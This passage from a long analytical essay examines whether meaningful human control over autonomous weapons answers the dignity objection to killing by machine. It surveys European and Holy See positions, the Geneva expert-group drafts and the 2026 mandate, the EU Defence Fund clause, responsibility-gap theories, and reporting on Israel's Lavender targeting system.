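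Britain has relied on existing law. Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* notes that the defence ministry had no plans in 2018 to change its very demanding definition of an autonomous system. In a 2022 policy paper, the ministry required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The German ministry's newer wording resembles this formula. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged more caution and asked the government to adopt a working definition, but it declined. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended that the armed forces rely much more on uncrewed and autonomous systems.

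The British position is at least consistent. If humanitarian law is the only test, a machine that passes it needs no further justification. Someone who shares Maas's objection will find the position incomplete because it relies only on humanitarian law, which he thinks is insufficient.

Two official Dutch advisory councils, one on foreign affairs and one on international law, advised in 2015 that people can have meaningful control without approving each shot, provided they set the criteria for targets and decide to launch the weapon with its likely effects in mind. The government agreed. The councils called a moratorium impractical at the time, but in 2021 they recommended an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, which the government also accepted. A Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, has chaired the Geneva expert group since 2024, so a country with a fairly permissive idea of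 control has had unusual influence over the talks.

Dahlmann and Dickow describe a Belgian parliamentary resolution of June 2018 that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Reitmeier writes that Belgium had already banned them by 2020, but a resolution is not a law. Belgium has gone further with other weapons. It outlawed anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, each time before an international treaty existed, so a European parliament that objects strongly enough to a weapon can ban it without waiting for a treaty.

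### Why the Holy See says only persons can judge

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, takes part in the Geneva talks as a member of the weapons convention. It wants a binding treaty against lethal autonomous weapons and a moratorium until there is one. Its case rests on a distinction between choosing and deciding, which Pope Francis explained to the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024. He said a machine can choose between options by applying fixed criteria or statistical inferences, but only human beings can decide, because a decision needs wisdom and a conscience. He concluded that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

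No improvement in accuracy would answer this argument, which explains why the Holy See demands so much more than Britain. But critics can still give the familiar reply that the officer makes the decision. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, gave a version that is harder to dismiss this way. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he criticised political and military leaders who shirk responsibility as decisions about life and death are increasingly "delegated" to machines. He called this a betrayal of the humanist principles that protect every civilisation.

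In his version of the objection, Leo faults people who delegate to a machine to avoid deciding, whether or not the machine really decides. The objection therefore also applies to an officer who approves a computer's list of targets without reading it. It applies less clearly to an officer who has studied an enemy position and uses an autonomous weapon to carry out her own judgement. A Catholic who accepts that some wars are just would still need a reason to condemn her.

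### Deterrence and double standards

Gahler and colleagues warned in 2018 that too many "self-imposed restrictions" could cause Europe to lose its technological edge if other powers did not accept similar limits. Some members raised the same fear in that year's debate, according to Psaledakis (2018), and a Green member answered with the principle that machines should not have power over life and death. The two sides were addressing different questions, since the critics were worried about the principle's consequences and its defender replied that it was right.

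The security risk of giving up weapons has become easier to see since Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they wanted every available means of deterring Russia. Mines are crude autonomous weapons by the Red Cross's definition, so these five governments have in effect decided that security outweighs one existing limit on killing without a human decision. Even the French ethics committee, whose deputy chairman Henri Bentégeat had commanded the French armed forces, wanted research to continue so that France could defend itself against the weapons the committee rejected.

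Gahler and colleagues' warning is an argument against giving up the weapons unilaterally, not against a treaty that rivals also observe. Russia, however, shows little interest in such a treaty. A ban limited to weapons that target people would reduce the military disadvantage but not remove it. Members of the European Parliament noted in 2026 that drones have caused more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon, and an army facing infantry under heavy jamming would be weaker without autonomous weapons that can target people.

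Other critics think Europeans apply the principle selectively. They ask why dignity should protect a soldier from a drone that selects him by itself when European governments send Ukraine shells and piloted drones that kill soldiers in far greater numbers. The French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer opposed a preventive ban on autonomous weapons in 2015 and instead proposed limits on their use, such as restricting them to targets that are military by nature.

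The law of war sometimes forbids one way of harming an enemy while permitting others. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, although an army may lawfully shoot the same soldiers dead. This precedent only partly applies to autonomous weapons, because blinding leaves a soldier with a lasting injury that a bullet might not have caused, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill no more painfully than a pilot does.

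Reitmeier concedes that the victims may not care whether a human or an algorithm killed them. Like Rosert and Sauer, she worries more about a society that relieves its conscience of the burden of killing, because it risks abandoning "the most basic civilized values". European armies have killed from a distance for a century, and it is still unclear whether doing so has had that effect.

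## Does the law require meaningful human control?

Most European politicians demand human control over weapons, whichever moral argument they prefer. No treaty in force explicitly requires it, but many lawyers think the ordinary rules of war already imply it, and since 2024 diplomats in Geneva have been trying to put the requirement in writing. How far such a requirement helps someone who shares Maas's objection depends on what the control is for. A good machine may need very little human control if the purpose is to make sure that soldiers hit lawful targets, but accuracy is not enough if the purpose is to respect the people they kill.

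### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, the British organisation that also wrote about target profiles, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 wanted to know what that meant, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Its later papers start from two premises that it expected almost everyone to accept. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, is not really in control.

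By 2016 Article 36 had worked out what real control would take:

- **Predictable technology.** The user can foresee how the weapon will behave, because its makers have tested it and can explain how it works.
- **Adequate information.** The user knows what the attack is meant to achieve, what the weapon will treat as a target and who else is in the area.
- **Timely human action.** Someone makes the judgement close enough to the attack for it still to fit, and can step in if things change.
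- **Limits on area and duration.** The longer a weapon searches and the more ground it covers, the less its user's information is worth.
- **Accountability.** Identifiable people answer for the result.

A drone that searches a valley for two days fails this test even if it is perfectly predictable, because its user can't know who will walk into the valley tomorrow. An officer who releases a weapon for five minutes against a ridge she is watching could pass it. The test's weak point is the word "attack", which humanitarian law defines broadly as acts of violence against the adversary, without fixing where one attack ends and the next begins. An army could therefore call a whole afternoon of strikes one attack and claim that a single approval gave it control over all of them.

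### Appropriate, effective or meaningful?

Article 36 accepted that other adjectives might work, but it had reasons to prefer "meaningful". "Appropriate" makes the standard depend on the circumstances, while "effective" and "sufficient" measure control by its results. Article 36 thought "meaningful" suggests a person for whom the decision means something, which makes it the wording closest to Maas's objection.

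The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no further role, whereas control suggests continuing influence over the weapon. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon, so it may sometimes be very low. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before soldiers receive them, but human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in an emergency.

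Maas asked for "effective human control", which sounds stricter than the American formula. An officer could still say her control is effective if her drones reliably destroy what she wants destroyed, however little she knows about the people they kill.

The Geneva drafts combined the vocabularies into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording was hard to object to, partly because it left open when the control had to happen. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether people must always oversee the selection of targets or could exercise control "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the weapon selects anything. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records his question. If indirect control is enough, a German officer who releases a weapon in the morning may still control what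 it does in the afternoon.

### What the existing rules presuppose

Some argue that current law already requires human control because its rules are addressed to people. The main treaty on how armies may attack, the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, places the duties to verify a target and weigh civilian harm on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Attackers must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This cannot become apparent to people who have stopped watching, so proponents conclude that the treaty presupposes someone who can notice and intervene.

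Lawyers such as the American Michael Schmitt reply that none of this rules out autonomous weapons. They argue that a commander who knows the weapon and the area can estimate the civilian harm in advance, as she would before a cruise missile strike. The protocol requires only feasible precautions, and nobody can recall a missile in its last seconds either. If the weapon's sensors recognise civilians better than a pilot does, using it may be the best precaution available. On this view, the law requires lawful results and reasonable planning, and armies may choose how to achieve them.

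The reply is enough to reject the demand that a person approve every target. But the law must require more than a lawful result, because a commander who shells a village without looking, and by luck hits only soldiers, has still broken her duty to verify her targets. Even on this reply, an advance estimate is useful only if the weapon is predictable, its area and running time are limited, and the commander has good information about who is there. Those are three of Article 36's five elements, and states that hold their officers responsible meet a fourth. Existing law is least clear about the fifth, that a person can still intervene.

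Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Engineers can fire a shell on a test range and measure what it does. With a weapon that has a learned target profile, they would have to know how it reacts to people and objects it has not encountered before. If the software went on learning in the field, soldiers would soon be using a different weapon from the one the lawyers examined. The duty to review is therefore a good argument for predictable weapons, but it applies before the fighting starts and doesn't put a person in charge of any particular attack. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

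States disagree about whether control is already a legal duty. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, in den Bosch moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restated existing humanitarian law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move implies that control would be a new duty. Turkey took the opposite view on the last day of the expert group's meeting in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate insisted that references to control and human judgement create no standards beyond existing law and should not be read as requiring constant direct control.

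Even on the more demanding view, humanitarian law requires human control as a means of obeying its other rules. That control protects the farmer with the spade and the soldier trying to surrender, but not the enemy soldier whom a machine correctly identifies and lawfully kills, and the dignity objection is about him.

### Humanity and public conscience

The Martens clause looks like a more promising legal basis for requiring human control. The Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, when governments could not agree how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Under the clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. It is now in the First Additional Protocol and the preamble to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The clause protects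 combatants as well as civilians, and a weapon could violate the dictates of public conscience even if it were accurate.

Lawyers have never agreed on what the clause does. The most cautious reading is that something isn't permitted just because no treaty prohibits it, since customary law still applies. Others use the clause to interpret rules whose meaning is unclear. Only the most ambitious reading treats humanity and public conscience as enough to outlaw a weapon by themselves. Campaigners need that reading if the clause is to prohibit killing by machine without a new treaty.

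In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an opinion, requested by the UN General Assembly, on whether nuclear weapons were lawful. The judges praised the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, as an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But they did not derive a ban from it, and they could not decide whether a state might use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. A court is therefore unlikely to find that the clause prohibits a small drone that shoots at soldiers. American diplomats have argued in Geneva that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

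It is also hard to establish what the public conscience dictates. Opinion surveys show wide opposition to killing by machine, but much of it disappears when respondents learn that the machine would spare civilians. Governments' positions are better legal evidence, but they conflict. A large group of states wants a ban, while several of the states most able to build the weapons do not consider them unlawful.

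The clause is more useful as an aid to interpretation. If it is unclear whether an attacker must remain able to call off an attack, the principle of humanity is a respectable reason to conclude that they must. This would strengthen the case for control over weapons that search for people for hours, but it would not prove that every killing by an autonomous weapon is unlawful.

### The guiding principles of 2019

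In 2019 the members of the weapons convention endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They affirmed that humanitarian law applies in full and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also agreed that "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms, should ensure compliance with international law. They did not affirm that people must control each use of force, and an interaction can be as slight as switching the weapon on.

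The principles slightly reflect the ethical objection, since states agreed that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide their work alongside international law. They also agreed not to anthropomorphise the technology when making policy. A critic of Maas could cite that agreement against his phrase about robots that lord over life and death. His defenders could answer that it also supports him, because a machine that is not a person can't take over a person's responsibility for killing.

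Seven years later, the principles have influenced the wording of drafts more than the design of weapons. The statement about accountability appears almost word for word in the Geneva text of December 2025.

### A European law with the phrase in it

The European Union has put meaningful human control into binding law, though only in a rule about subsidies. The European Defence Fund supports joint military research and development, with nearly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Under Article 10(6) of the 2021 regulation that created it, the fund may not finance the development of "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over "selection and engagement decisions when carrying out strikes against humans".

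The clause is stricter than anything the German government has promised in one respect, because human control must extend to the selection of targets and not just the launch of the weapon. In other respects it is weak. It requires only the possibility of control, so a manufacturer could qualify by fitting a mode in which an operator approves each target, even if the army that buys the weapon never uses that mode. Software that recognises tanks also seems to be eligible, although the crews die when the tanks are destroyed, unless officials count a strike on a crewed vehicle as a strike against humans. The regulation exempts early warning systems and defensive countermeasures, and it does not define meaningful human control.

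The EU repeated the exclusion in a 2023 law that subsidises joint purchases of arms. Neither law prevents a member state from developing or buying such a weapon with its own money. The clause shows that legislators can write the phrase into a binding text without first agreeing on a philosophy of control, but officials who assess funding applications have a much easier job than a court judging an attack.

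The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, does not apply to weapons or other systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). If a police force later uses a military system for law enforcement, the act does apply. The legislators explained in the preamble that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The act therefore provides for human oversight of software that sorts job applications, including safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking, but leaves software that sorts people into targets and non-targets to international law, on which states don't agree.

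### What the Geneva drafts contain

The expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on elements for a possible agreement. In an earlier version, from November 2024, states would have banned weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By the end of 2025 that ban had gone. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the group's official initials, such control is something "needed to ensure" that the weapons comply with the law, and states "should" bring it about by several measures:

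- A human being assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those in charge can anticipate the weapon's effects, and they limit its types of targets, its running time, its area and the number of its attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for example through machine learning.
- People can switch it off in time, "and/or" it destroys or disables itself.
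- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

This is close to Article 36's list. The largest gap is in the fourth measure, where "and/or" permits a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it eventually destroys itself. No measure requires anyone to look at the person under attack.

The December text does not contain the word "dignity". Its one mention of ethics is that the person assessing the legal obligations should also have "due regard for ethical considerations". A general section also includes the Martens clause. Rohrbach reported that by September 2026 negotiators had removed even the reference to ethical standards. So the drafts contain a remedy for the loss of human control but hardly any trace of the moral objection that led Maas to demand it. Negotiators may have dropped the objection to reach consensus, since a state can accept that control helps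 its soldiers obey the law without conceding that killing by machine is wrong.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few countries had forced fundamental changes and the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute, according to a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. One change of wording may affect the meaning. The phrase in the December draft was "human judgement and control", but in September both in den Bosch and the Turkish delegate spoke of "control and human judgement". Read literally, the new order leaves room for control by something other than a human.

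### Which weapons the September report covers

The report characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention and with loss of life. In den Bosch stated that only the system's capability counts, so a manufacturer can't escape the definition by declaring that a weapon is meant for use against tanks.

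He also explained how to treat a weapon that soldiers send against a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The weapon counts as autonomous if they give it only a category and it finds the members of that category itself. A drone that an officer sends against a platoon she has identified therefore seems to fall outside the definition, while one that looks for any soldiers in a valley falls inside it.

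This is surprisingly close to the best version of the dignity argument, which depends on whether someone judged that an attack on these particular people was warranted. The match is imperfect because in den Bosch's explanation included no time limit, so the platoon might have surrendered, or left the position to medics, by the time the drone arrives.

The international lawyer Aurel Sari finds a different problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only technology that was "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final version covers any components "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may spot the target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. Sari points out that the combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which components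 belong to the weapon. Any sensor that could contribute might then need its own legal review. It would also be unclear where in the network a human should exercise control.

### What the Red Cross wants to add

The International Committee of the Red Cross called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but thought it lacked two essential rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words come from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines.

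Its second proposal would limit the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Other objects become military targets only through their use or location. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of schoolchildren by the time a weapon programmed the day before finds it. A warship is very unlikely to switch to civilian use like this. Earlier drafts contained a similar restriction, but negotiators had removed it by the summer of 2026.

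The Red Cross gives almost entirely practical reasons for protecting people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. It refers to ethical concerns in general terms but never to dignity. This makes the proposal easier for sceptical governments to accept, but it also invites the reply Rosert and Sauer predicted, that better machines will remove the danger.

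### The mandate of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/80/57*, adopted in late 2025, called for the group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations". The assembly's disarmament committee had backed that text by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the final report did not reflect all the progress made, but judged it good enough to start from.

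The review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ran over into Saturday, 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed hardest for a binding treaty and wanted states to finish negotiating it within a year. An all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, and the talks ended just before five in the morning, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The legal news site Jurist reported that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, while the Guardian put the number at more than 100.

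The conference adopted a two-year mandate. In 2027 and 2028 the expert group is to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and states will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced by Ziegler. The mandate does go further than the previous one, which since 2023 had allowed the group to formulate only elements of an instrument. Now the group may draft the instrument itself. But Austria had warned in September that further deliberation without a clear aim would solve nothing, and states still haven't decided on the aim.

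The main positions are easier to tell apart by what they would do about control than by whether they support it:

| Who | View of human control | What they want from Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate" judgement, varying with the weapon | Voluntary norms |
| Russia | Important, but each state chooses its form | Further discussion, no new prohibitions |
| Austria | Humans must always stay in control | A binding protocol, as soon as possible |
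| Germany | Context-appropriate, without constant interaction | Negotiations, legal force left open |
| United Kingdom | Human involvement suited to the context | A new mandate with broad support |
| Red Cross | Meaningful control, plus a ban on targeting people | A binding treaty |

Russia's position shows that a government can accept the general principle of human control without changing anything about its weapons. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that human control helps to ensure compliance with humanitarian law, but he said in the same statement that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control for themselves. He also expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war.

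The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and kept to the older, more demanding phrase. Its statement *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), issued midway through the conference week, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Three days after the conference ended, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

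If states agree on a binding protocol in the next two years, its effect will depend on how they interpret it. Before the September report was final, Turkey stated for the record that the word "must" in the text only reflects obligations each state already has. If governments ratified a protocol with that interpretation, it would require no more human control than current law does.

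## Would human control answer the objection?

If the Geneva talks produced a protocol that strictly required human control, whether it satisfied someone who shares Maas's objection would depend on what that control achieved. Human control could ensure that a person once again recognises the victims as human beings and judges that attacking them is warranted. It could ensure that someone answers for their deaths. It could also prevent errors, such as an attack on a farmer with a spade. An army can get one of these benefits without the others, though people often speak as if human control provided them all at once.

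A commander might approve an area and a time window for an autonomous drone and never see a target. If she knows the drone well, it is fair to hold her responsible for what it does, and if only soldiers are in the area, it may make few mistakes. But if the window lasts all day, nobody has considered the people who die in the afternoon. An operator who approves each target on a screen has at least looked at something for every victim. But if he has only a few seconds for each one, he won't catch many errors, and it seems unfair to blame him for those he misses.

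| Arrangement | Does a person judge that attacking these people is warranted? | Can someone fairly answer for the deaths? | Does it prevent errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer releases a drone for five minutes against a position she is watching | Yes | Yes | Mostly, unless the situation suddenly changes |
| Officer approves an area for a whole day and never sees a target | No | Yes, if she understands the weapon | Only as well as the sensors allow |
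| Operator approves each target that a computer proposes, within seconds | In name only | Doubtful, because he had no time to check | Very few |
| Software blocks unlawful attacks and nobody watches | No | Perhaps whoever deployed it | Possibly many |

### Who answers for the dead?

Robert Sparrow, who later developed the argument about respect between persons, raised the problem of responsibility in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict what a machine that learns from experience will do. The commander sent it on the mission but did not choose the victims. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that no one could fairly be held responsible for the crime. Philosophers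 call this a responsibility gap, and Sparrow argued that it is wrong to fight with weapons that make it possible.

Sparrow thought the gap in responsibility also wrongs the dead, because the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them. This brings his argument close to the one from dignity. But his argument applies only when the machine does something wrong that nobody could have foreseen. If a cheap drone mistakes a spade for a rifle, the failure is fairly predictable, and the people who built the drone or sent it to a village can be held responsible.

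One reply is that commanders accept the risk when they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. An officer who knows her weapon is unpredictable is in a similar position. But if it bombs surrendering soldiers, she has taken a reckless risk rather than decided to kill them, so she would answer for something less than murder. If she took every reasonable precaution, she may not be to blame at all. This can also happen without autonomous weapons, as the German courts found after the Kunduz air strike.

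Another reply is to make states liable without proof of fault, as Dederer and Geiß have suggested. But a state that pays damages has not accepted responsibility in Sparrow's sense, because nobody has to justify the killing.

The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. An officer who volunteers could hardly call this unfair later, but a junior operator who signs because his job requires it could. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such operators to the crumple zone of a car because they absorb the blame when a complicated system fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal courts usually require knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently, so a signature might not be enough to convict.

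These replies close most of the responsibility gap, at least for the crude weapons now in use. They do much less to answer the dignity argument, which requires judgement as well as accountability. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes avoiding responsibility gaps as the purpose of meaningful human control, and if so, such control was never meant to answer Maas.

### Responding to reasons

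Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who teach philosophy in Delft, wanted to explain what makes control meaningful. They began with a theory by the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting under a severe phobia lacks this control, because good reasons to act differently have no effect. The Delft philosophers treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and set two conditions:

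1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
2. **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

A good record does not prove that a system meets the tracking condition. The philosophers describe a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It learned to look for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

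The tracing condition allows the responsible decision to come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. The condition is not met if the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Even if everyone means well, no single person then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

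Both conditions can be applied to a hypothetical strike by a loitering munition. An officer launches the munition over a wood where scouts saw an enemy mortar crew an hour earlier. It circles for 40 minutes without a radio link and dives on the first person who matches its profile of an armed soldier.

The officer would want the weapon to spare a soldier who throws down his rifle, and a forester with a chainsaw. If its camera can't recognise either, the weapon fails the tracking condition, even if by luck it meets only the mortar crew. Engineers could improve the software, or the officer could use the weapon somewhere it has less to recognise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the second solution. They also think that if a self-driving car can't cope with cyclists, separate lanes could keep it under control. In a wood without civilians, the weapon wouldn't meet the forester, but it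 could still meet a soldier trying to surrender.

The munition meets the tracing condition if the officer knows how often it confuses chainsaws with rifles and realises that she will have to answer for the result. It fails if she has only the manufacturer's accuracy figure and nobody else involved meets the condition. The philosophers doubt that commanders can currently meet it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before each use, including whether the enemy could hack the weapon and whether her staff could switch it off at once.

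Even a munition that meets both conditions may not satisfy the dignity argument, which requires that someone who knows the situation has judged that these people should die. The tracking condition doesn't guarantee this, because the reasons can come from designers or legislators as well as from the officer. A weapon could meet it by applying rules that a parliament approved ten years earlier. The tracing condition requires someone to understand the weapon and its possible effects, but not to know who is in the wood. A sufficiently good drone could therefore meet both conditions while roaming a valley for two days with nobody watching.

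A defender of the theory can reply that it doesn't specify which reasons are relevant. If respect for the victims requires a fresh human judgement, then a weapon that attacks without one doesn't respond to a relevant reason. This is a fair way to combine the two ideas, but the theory of control is then only applying a standard taken from the dignity argument.

Under the theory, a person can also be in control of an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander meets both conditions if she knows her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. She is clearly guilty, and the weapon did what she wanted. They acknowledge that their conditions are necessary for meaningful control but don't make an attack right.

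### Lavender

Lavender is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because Israeli officers reportedly approved the people it marked as targets before aircraft bombed them. It is therefore a good test of whether human approval protects dignity.

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, described the system from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the reporting, the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its height, it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Ynetnews reported that the army approved the system for wide use after checking a random sample of its results and putting its accuracy at 90 percent.

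Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. One said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The army often attacked the men at night in their homes, while their families were there, and used another program, "Where's Daddy?", to learn when they had arrived. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

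Before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would approve it, according to testimony in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, superiors shouted at intelligence officers to bring more targets. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

If officers had spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names, the approvals would have taken about 206 hours in total. Ten officers could have finished in under 21 hours each. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and checking whether each target was male would catch only the women among them. But 37,000 is the number of people the system marked, and officers may have approved far fewer strikes. The error rate is also uncertain, because it would no longer be 10 percent if officers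 lowered the score at which someone counted as a militant.

The army rejected the account in a statement reprinted in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess the civilian harm from each strike. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

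Much of this statement is about the army's rules, while the officers described its practice. Both could be true if officers treated 20 seconds as an independent check. The denial that any such software exists directly contradicts the officers, and it looks weak. About a week later, the Guardian reported on a recording of a February 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel explained how his unit had used machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The recording supports the claim that the army had this kind of tool, but it isn't evidence of how carefully officers used it eight months later.

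Researchers outside Israel have since raised doubts about the tools without being able to inspect them. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but added that nobody could fully check the reports without access to the systems. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (September 2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that concluded that Lavender violates humanitarian law.

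That same month the documentary *NAZA*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, opened in Venice with testimony from 24 anonymous members of Israel's military and intelligence services (Tech Times UK, *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza*, 2026). The army accused the filmmakers of giving a "distorted, misleading and disingenuous picture" of how it plans strikes (Kampmark, *The language of extermination*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presented the other side in an interview about how the army uses AI to estimate and reduce civilian harm.

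Twenty-four witnesses are stronger evidence than six, though the two groups may overlap, and Abraham was behind both the film and the original report. Their accounts make it reasonable to believe that the army used software to mark people on a large scale and that many checks were hasty. But the exact figures rest on anonymous testimony, and no independent investigator appears to have examined the software or the approval records.

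The latest reporting puts more of the blame on political leaders. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. According to the summary in Anadolu's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), the chief of staff told the cabinet after 48 hours that the army had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000.

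If these accounts are right, Israeli commanders were firmly in control. They knew roughly how often the system was wrong, accepted this and got the speed they wanted. Lavender might then meet both of the Delft philosophers' conditions, with the commanders in the position of the officer who knowingly launches an unlawful attack. Individual approval did little for the victims. An officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds to check that it belongs to a man has not judged that killing him is warranted, let alone killing his children. This case and that of the officer who releases an autonomous weapon for five minutes against soldiers she can see together suggest that approving every target is neither necessary nor sufficient for respecting the people under attack.

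### How often do people overrule a machine?

The officers in Gaza were under pressure and many were grieving, so their conduct doesn't show how people treat a computer's advice in calmer conditions. Researchers who study automation bias have tested this.

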